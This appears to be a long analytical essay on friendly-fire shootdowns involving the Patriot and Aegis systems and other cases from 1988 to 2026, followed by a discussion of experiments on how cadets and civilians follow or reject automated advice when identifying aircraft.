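Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry found. Ground crew had checked the second jet's IFF before the engines were started, and its navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly. At about 5,500 metres the pilot began to descend towards the base.

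The descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The crew of a nearby battery, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

The crew knew little beyond what their own display showed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

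The crew could have waited. The board estimated that they had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed. Hawley's 2007 study put the time at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the board had witness statements and the jet's data recorder, so its estimate deserves more weight. Waiting would still have seemed dangerous, because if the label was right, a missile was about to hit their radar.

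### Whether a person fired at the Tornado

Accounts differ on whether the battery fired automatically. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Hawley supports this indirectly, since he writes that commanders later changed the procedure so that the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing at once. But the RAF board wrote that the "crew launched the missile" and considered what would have happened if they had delayed firing. US Central Command also concluded the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

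A person most likely ordered the shot, because the two official findings concern this battery, while Breaking Defense was describing Patriot batteries in general. However, neither finding gives the position of the mode switch. The word "autonomous" may have added to the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but the board used the word to mean that the battery had no direct link to headquarters.

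Even if a person did fire, that person had almost no independent evidence. The missing IFF reply may have looked like confirmation that the track was a missile, but the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile already included the lack of a reply, so the crew were in effect counting it twice.

### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

On March 24, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was hostile.

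The F-16 pilot knew that a missile radar was tracking the jet, but not whose radar it was. Other aircrews in the same position had dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called a radar control plane to get the battery to break its lock, according to the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The pilot could have made the same call, but it would have taken time, and a Patriot had killed two airmen the day before.

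It is less clear what was happening at the battery. *The Washington Post*, quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), reported that the system had "apparently" locked on and prepared to fire. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) cites a defence official who said the crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the main battery. To explain why the battery was in automatic operation, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire. If that is true, nobody was at the console to correct the computer's mistake, and the F-16's missile may have been the only thing that prevented a third shootdown.

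### A safeguard that released the shot

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

Just after midnight on April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The table combines three accounts of what happened on the ground. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of its investigation. *Blue On Blue* (2004) is by Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion and relied partly on unnamed sources. The third account is Hawley's.

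| Step | What the computer showed | What people knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first battery detects one of the jets | An Iraqi missile | Friendly aircraft were in the region | Check the track's speed |
| The battalion's command centre receives the report | A missile track | One battery had reported a missile | Ask that battery for the speed |
| A second battery, Echo, detects the jet | A missile heading for Echo itself | The other battery and the command centre also saw a missile | Check the speed |
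| The tactical director at the command centre orders launchers to "ready" | The same missile, seconds from impact | The director did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode | Have the batteries leave automatic mode first |
| Two interceptors launch | Soon afterwards, a destroyed target | The crews thought they had stopped a missile | Abort the interceptors in flight |

The accounts differ on what was ordered. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered two missiles launched, while Hawley says the tactical director only wanted to prepare. Riggs, writing almost 13 years before Hawley's 2017 paper, also describes an order to bring up the launchers, which set off an automated launch. Central Command may have described the order by its effect, the launch.

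There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories. One interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached where the missile should have been. It found the F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

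Central Command wrote that matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same missile. But if several radars produced the false track together, their agreement came from the fault and could not confirm that the missile was real.

According to Riggs, a third battery, Alpha, held fire despite orders to launch when the symbol for the other F/A-18 also changed to a missile. Alpha was about 100 miles further south, a distance that would take a missile flying at three times the speed of sound more than two and a half minutes to cover. Its officers used the extra time to examine the flight data. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while its link to the command centre was down. Echo's officers had the authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system enough to do so.

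Riggs's account calls for some caution because it says in one place that the Tornado appeared as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile, whereas the RAF board found that it appeared as an anti-radiation missile. It is also hard to check what the crews saw, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

### Failed IFF and isolated batteries

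IFF failure is a strong explanation for the loss of the Tornado. The RAF board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during its mission. It thought the most likely cause was a failed power supply, which might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. It judged that a reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented Patriot from classifying the jet as a missile and the crew from firing. The board also blamed the missing Mode 1 codes, but loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

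No comparable public evidence exists for the F/A-18. Central Command's summary does not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile. If interference placed a false track away from the real aircraft, even a working transponder might not have exposed the mistake.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was also isolated, and the board considered it likely that a wider view of the airspace would have helped its crew recognise a friendly jet with broken IFF. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, reanalysed the board's findings and concluded that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed.

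But the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were linked to their command centre, and those links spread the mistake. The flight plan would have been a more independent check, as would a report from an airborne radar that had followed the jets since they left their target.

### Software, automatic mode and training

The RAF board also blamed Patriot's software settings. Engineers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world, which made the criteria very broad. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria while following the published speed and height procedures for its return, which is good evidence for the board's view.

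In the F/A-18 case, the display slowed a useful check because an operator had to open a separate tab, "track amplification data", to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile. Riggs reports that the interceptors were leaving the launchers before anyone could look.

Automatic mode played a clear part only in the F/A-18 shootdown. In semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to "ready" would have prepared them, but someone would still have had to approve the shot. The operators were so confident by then that they might have approved it anyway, but they would have had a few more seconds to check the speed. The standby rule added a human step without making clear that this step would fire the weapon.

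Training contributed to both shootdowns. Hawley's 2007 study quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In the Tornado case, the RAF board similarly found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The two inquiries shared information, so their findings are not fully independent. A newspaper report archived by the AI Incident Database (2004) called the Tornado battery's crew inexperienced, while the RAF board described them as fully trained. Both descriptions could be true if the training was too narrow.

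Still, the crews did not fire at everything the computer labelled a missile. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 alongside the nine real missiles, about 96% of the missile symbols were wrong, yet Patriot fired at only two friendly aircraft. Many of the false tracks may not have met the criteria for firing, so these figures do not measure how good the operators' judgement was. But people did overrule the display in some cases. Before the invasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst into a command post in Kuwait shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs's team that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

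The F/A-18 track was harder to doubt. According to Riggs's sources, it did not look like any of the earlier false tracks, other batteries appeared to confirm it, and it seemed to be heading for the crew's position. Training in how the system fails might have taught the crew that several batteries could report the same false missile.

### How the Army bought the software

Ding looks for the causes much earlier, in the way the Army bought Patriot's software. In 1985 Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software and followed the waterfall model, in which developers finalise the requirements, then design, build and test the system. Soldiers try it only near the end, when basic changes are expensive.

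Ding draws on interviews with people who built and tested such systems, including Hawley, and on government auditors' findings about earlier Patriot development. The auditors reported that the Army went ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and says the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. The misclassification fault that testers found before 2003 fits the same pattern.

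Ding contrasts this explanation with two older theories of accidents. "Normal accidents" theory holds that failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. "High reliability" theory holds that experienced, watchful organisations can prevent most of them. Ding argues that more experience would not have helped Patriot operators reduce the risk much, because they had so little time and information. Alpha's decision to hold fire suggests this view is too pessimistic when a crew has two or three minutes, but it may well be right when the crew has ten seconds.

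The case for blaming procurement has other limits. Ding compares three sets of accidents involving traditionally developed software with one success, a program that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The comparison cannot show how much traditional development raises the risk, because it includes no traditionally developed systems that had no accidents. Blaming procurement also doesn't explain the Tornado's power supply or the battery's missing communications equipment. The Army could also have taught crews about the known faults without changing any software.

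Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to predict the interference behind the F/A-18 shootdown. But soldiers at a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have reduced the problem. White's father told Riggs that the pilots in his son's squadron got no warning either, except the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

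### Taking away Patriot's authority to fire

The Air Force had operational control of the Army's Patriot units. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot.

This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission and get an answer. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries fired no more missiles during the invasion, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that they needed to intercept. All nine missiles that Patriot engaged had come in roughly the first two weeks of a 30-day campaign. If Iraq had kept firing at that rate, about ten more would have threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Hawley says similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

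Letting batteries engage only ballistic missiles on their own authority would have had smaller drawbacks, but it would not have saved White, because the computer had labelled his jet as a ballistic missile.

Britain concentrated on the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that each jet test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado's cockpit warning to show every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairing Mode 4 and creating safe return corridors. These corridors could help an aircraft whose transponder has failed without its aircrew knowing, provided that the Patriot crews know the route.

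### Later tests and Hawley's warning

The Army planned to move the firing decision from two people in a battery's control van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, similar to the team in an Aegis ship's combat centre. The 2006 test of this arrangement and the new software again produced simulated fratricides, and Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the training standard prepared them for. Hawley reports that the request to release the software to units barely addressed these problems.

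By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Instructors showed trainees incidents like those of 2003 and taught them how to question the computer's labels. But courses were not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when a test went off script and gave operators a situation they had not practised. He gave no error rate, and his judgement does not cover software or training introduced since.

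Friendly fire remains a danger. On the night of March 1, 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E jets during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not identify the weapon or the cause in the announcement, so the case does not show whether Patriot has improved.

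Hawley concludes from 35 years with Patriot that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He says officials would claim that a weapon was under "positive human control" when this meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably decided to fire themselves, but they had learned to trust the system and had little practice recognising when it was wrong.

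## Shootdowns in which people made the identification

In both Patriot shootdowns, the computer labelled a friendly jet as a missile and the crew believed the label. Crews also misidentify aircraft that their computer has not labelled as a threat, and a fair judgement of Patriot has to account for those mistakes. The two best-documented cases happened aboard US Navy cruisers with the Aegis combat system. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. In 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg mistook two American jets for cruise missiles and fired at both.

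### What Aegis recorded about Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to check the crew's account. The table compares the tapes with the message the crew sent that evening.

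| | Aegis tapes | Crew's message |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF replies | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

At first the Pentagon repeated much of the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. In fact, it was climbing and inside the corridor.

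The tapes don't support the claim that the computer recognised an airliner and the crew ignored it. Only military aircraft used Mode II, but both airliners and military aircraft used Mode III, and Iranian military aircraft had sent Mode III replies while flying along civilian routes. The ship had no official list of airline codes, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator had labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" under a standing rule when the aircraft crossed the coast. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

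The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily from 2,500 feet, about a minute after take-off, to almost 13,000 feet. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

### How the crew came to see an F-14

The F-14 label came from a separate IFF control box. The ship's identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, which set the box to receive replies from that distance. The setting did not follow the aircraft, and the supervisor left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the box kept picking up replies from around the airport as Flight 655 flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply. The Aegis computer never attached that reply to the airliner's track.

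The crew associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor labelled the track "F-14" on the large display. The supervisor had checked the airline schedule when the track first appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

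The crew also treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. They had called repeatedly on a military and a civilian distress frequency. On the civilian one, they addressed an "unidentified aircraft" on a certain course and speed, which the pilot might not have recognised as his own. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that only one call specifically identified the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the frigate USS Sides' call about a minute before the launch, which included the airliner's code. ICAO also found that Vincennes had no means of hearing the pilot talk to air traffic controllers. The ICAO conclusions reprinted in *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) give no sign that the pilots were unfit. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with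 the climb to monitor the distress frequency.

In the last minute, the sailor coordinating the air picture reported over the intercom, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what they expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor was reading out the range, which was falling, and that he or his listeners mistook it for the altitude.

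*Machine Failing* describes a third explanation, confusion over track numbers. Aegis first assigned the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number used by Sides. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft far away, so anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft's data. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out confusion over 4474. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. This lookup could explain the 445 knots in the crew's message, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the reports of a descent.

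The 7,800-foot figure probably came instead from a reading taken as the airliner fell into the sea. The plane passed through that altitude only then, 33 seconds after the missile hit, but at least one sailor apparently remembered the reading as having come before the launch.

The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to watch a small readout and compare successive numbers. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis for the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator of rising or falling altitude, but RCA left it out. Even so, Rogers's main air-defence adviser had the readout directly in front of him and did not look at it. He told investigators he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

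### Whether the false descent decided the shot

Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He added that the crew would have assumed the track was hostile even without the F-14 label.

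An invented example shows how much a report of descent can matter. Suppose one in ten unidentified aircraft approaching the ship is an attacker, 80% of attackers descend and 95% of airliners climb. A climbing aircraft then has about a 2% chance of being an attacker, and a descending one about 64%. If the captain already puts the chance of an attack at 50%, those chances rise to 17% for a climbing aircraft and 94% for a descending one. Crowe was right that a climb did not rule out an attack, but the false report of a descent could have made a weak case for firing look strong.

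The crew of Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same aircraft. Two sailors recalled identifying it as an airliner on a pilgrimage route and telling an officer, who did not remember being told. Their captain decided it was no threat, partly because it was not sending radar signals and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. However, his decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards Sides and his ship was not in a gun battle.

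### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman launched strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official as saying the carrier's strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence.

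Link 16, the radio network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. It failed that evening from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, Marine Corps Times reports. The ship's IFF had also been faulty, sometimes displaying old replies, missing replies in the newer encrypted Mode 5 or failing to match replies to tracks shared by other ships.

As the jets were returning, the cruiser had to reduce its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was malfunctioning, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that its members did not know the IFF was faulty. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

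Two F/A-18s then appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). At 11:25 p.m. GMT, Gettysburg fired at the first jet, which was preparing to land on the carrier. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

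Also at 11:25, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

The investigation report was released in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and said "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly. They did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse, because the captain could have understood the faults and reduced the risk. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with passages TWZ quotes, which list the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances.

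Lack of joint training probably made the mistake more likely. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had planned ten days of joint training at sea before the deployment but cut them to two because it was short of refuelling ships. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and some of the watch team did not know when the jets were due back.

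U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a "lack of forceful backup", a Navy term for speaking up firmly when a colleague may be making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for not voicing concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology. The crew of Gettysburg assumed that a friendly jet would appear as friendly, although the equipment could not reliably show that. In the earlier Vincennes shootdown, the display showed the correct altitude and the crew overlooked it.

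### Two helicopters, an airliner and four fighters

After the 1988 Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty called visual identification the only sure way to distinguish a friendly or civilian aircraft from a hostile one. Visual identification failed on April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hind gunships and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were using the wrong Mode I code for the area, and the fighters did not get a lasting reply in the encrypted Mode 4. The crew of an airborne radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not tell the F-15 pilots that the helicopters were friendly.

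On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. AIN (2020) reports that just over two hours before the shootdown, the military had told air traffic controllers that airline departures would need clearance. Iran's civil aviation authority said that the crew had not realigned their radar after moving the launcher, so the radar's directions were off by 107 degrees, and that the operator fired without approval after failing to reach a command centre. Some caution is warranted because this account comes from the state whose forces fired the missiles.

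It is less certain who made the identification when three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets, according to TWZ (2026). TWZ could not confirm the story but noted that the damage to one jet and the survival of all six crew members suggested small air-to-air missiles. If the report is correct, a fighter pilot probably made the identification.

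On December 4, 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It was unclear whether a weapon had hit the jet, and a full investigation was under way. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) also describes the finding as preliminary and does not establish whether a person or software made the wrong identification.

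### Expected attacks and unused data

The crews of Vincennes, Gettysburg and the Iranian battery all had good reason to expect an attack. Such an expectation is sometimes correct. USS Stark's crew had failed to stop an attacking jet in 1987, and Rogers had that case in mind a year later. Crews on alert also let many harmless aircraft pass, but investigators rarely study those decisions.

Recent experience can mislead a crew about how common military aircraft are. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, US crews in the Gulf area challenged 150 aircraft or other contacts. At least 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But more than 1,700 airline flights crossed the region in one week that July. A sailor who judged by the aircraft the Navy had challenged would have greatly overestimated the share of air traffic that was military.

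Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems also failed in different ways. On Vincennes, the IFF picked up a reply from the wrong place. On Gettysburg, it could not reliably show a friendly reply. In the Black Hawk case, the helicopters were sending the wrong code. Better evidence was available in all three cases, but the person deciding to fire did not have it or did not use it.

These cases and the Patriot ones are too few to show whether people make such mistakes more or less often than Patriot's computer did. At 1,775 airline flights a week, about 92,000 would have crossed the Gulf region in the year or so before the Vincennes shootdown, when US warships were escorting tankers. US crews shot down one of them. In Iraq, Patriot batteries hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. The rates are also hard to compare because many of the airliners never came near a US warship.

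The share of engagements that were false is also hard to compare. Gettysburg's strike group shot down at least four real threats that night and fired at two friendly jets, so a third of its six known engagements were false. Patriot's share was 18%, but that figure covers a whole campaign rather than a single night known for its mistakes.

### Errors a better machine would catch or repeat

Better software could have exposed the main errors on Vincennes. Simply comparing successive altitudes would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The software could also have warned that the Mode II reply came from a place the airliner had already left. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, but a computer could have shown that the corridor was 20 miles wide. After the shootdown, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the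 large screens and an IFF setting that would follow the selected track. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays.

If the machine had been allowed to fire, the outcome would have depended on its rule for firing. It would have spared Flight 655 if the rule required a descent, but would have shot it down, possibly sooner than the crew did, if the rule treated an "assumed enemy" label, a steady approach and no answer to warnings as grounds to fire. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.

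On Gettysburg, software could have warned the new shift that the IFF was unreliable. With the flight plan, it could also have listed the jets that had not yet landed. But the carrier's staff had not sent the air-defence plan to every unit involved, and software on a unit without the plan could not have checked it. Software that treated every unidentified track near the carrier as a missile would have made the same mistake as the crew.

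In the Flight 752 case, a machine that used only the misaligned radar would probably also have made the error. One that compared the radar track with the airliner's transponder signal or the airport's position might have caught it. In the Black Hawk case, a program trained on pictures of both types of helicopter might have told them apart, but one that relied on IFF codes would have had the same wrong code as the pilots.

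A software error can also affect more than one crew. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found the same IFF problem on other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ. Until the Navy fixed the problem, any of those ships could have failed to recognise a friendly jet, whether a person or a computer was deciding when to fire.

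## What experiments show about people relying on machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice from a machine. The researcher decides when the machine will be wrong, gives many people the same kind of advice and counts how often they follow it. Shootdown investigations can explain individual mistakes, but they can't show this rate because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew overrules a wrong label or accepts a correct one.

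People can make opposite mistakes with machine advice. Automation bias can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that was correct, or more reliable than the person's own judgement. Real incidents can be hard to sort into these categories. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the answer, but the ship's tapes contain no such identification.

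### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited from the US Military Academy at West Point took part. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten timed rounds, the last five of which were harder. In most of the timed rounds, a supposed team member then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm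 or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right.

The main results come from the easier rounds, because the harder pictures hid one of the three features completely. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds that had AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because the AI was right in about half of these rounds. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95% intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

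The cause of the difference is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

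Someone who is close to guessing also has good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested. Participants could not have known that this description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may therefore have been reasonable reliance on advice that turned out to be wrong.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as fully tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group responded very differently to the AI and the human analyst. The experiment may therefore have measured mostly how far people rely on advice in general, rather than on machine advice in particular.

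The three-year gap between the surveys also weakens the comparison, because chatbots came into wide use in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that the pictures require no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they also argue that familiarity with AI changes how people use its advice, and if so, the survey date should matter. Civilians surveyed in 2025 would have made a fairer comparison.

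### How many people refused correct advice

In the same experiment, algorithm aversion appeared about equally common in both groups, at 45.1% of rounds for civilians and 44.4% for cadets, but these percentages probably include many people who did not refuse any advice. If the two groups were equally averse, whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them accept good advice.

Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but judging by the number of rounds, they appear to have included the others as well. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds had AI advice, so about 1,580 easier rounds should have had it. The analysis covers 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives about 520, and the analysis covers 516. Since the AI was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted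 the first answer only about half the time, so an analysis of only those rounds would have covered about half as many.

Participants who gave the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer therefore seem to have been counted as averse. If half the advice was correct, civilians kept their answer in 718 of about 796 rounds with correct advice (90%), and cadets in 229 of about 258 (89%). The table estimates how many of these were real refusals, assuming that participants' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds.

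| Easier rounds with correct AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 796 | 258 |
| Already right before the advice | 414 | 199 |
| Wrong at first, then changed | 78 | 29 |
| Wrong at first, kept the wrong answer | 304 | 30 |
| **Share of useful corrections refused** | **80%** | **51%** |

On this estimate, civilians refused four out of five useful corrections and cadets refused about half. The difference may be smaller, because the time limit probably made the first answers less accurate. If only 65% of the cadets' first answers were right, the cadets refused 68% of useful corrections. But the published counts are not enough to show that the groups were equally averse, and the cadets may well have been better both at rejecting bad advice and at accepting good advice.

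The figures for wrong advice have the same problem, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. Under the table's assumption, it misled civilians in 35% of the rounds where it could do so and cadets in 10%, a larger gap than the published one.

Kahn and colleagues point out that even a participant who really did refuse the machine's advice may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of machines.

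### Does knowing about AI help?

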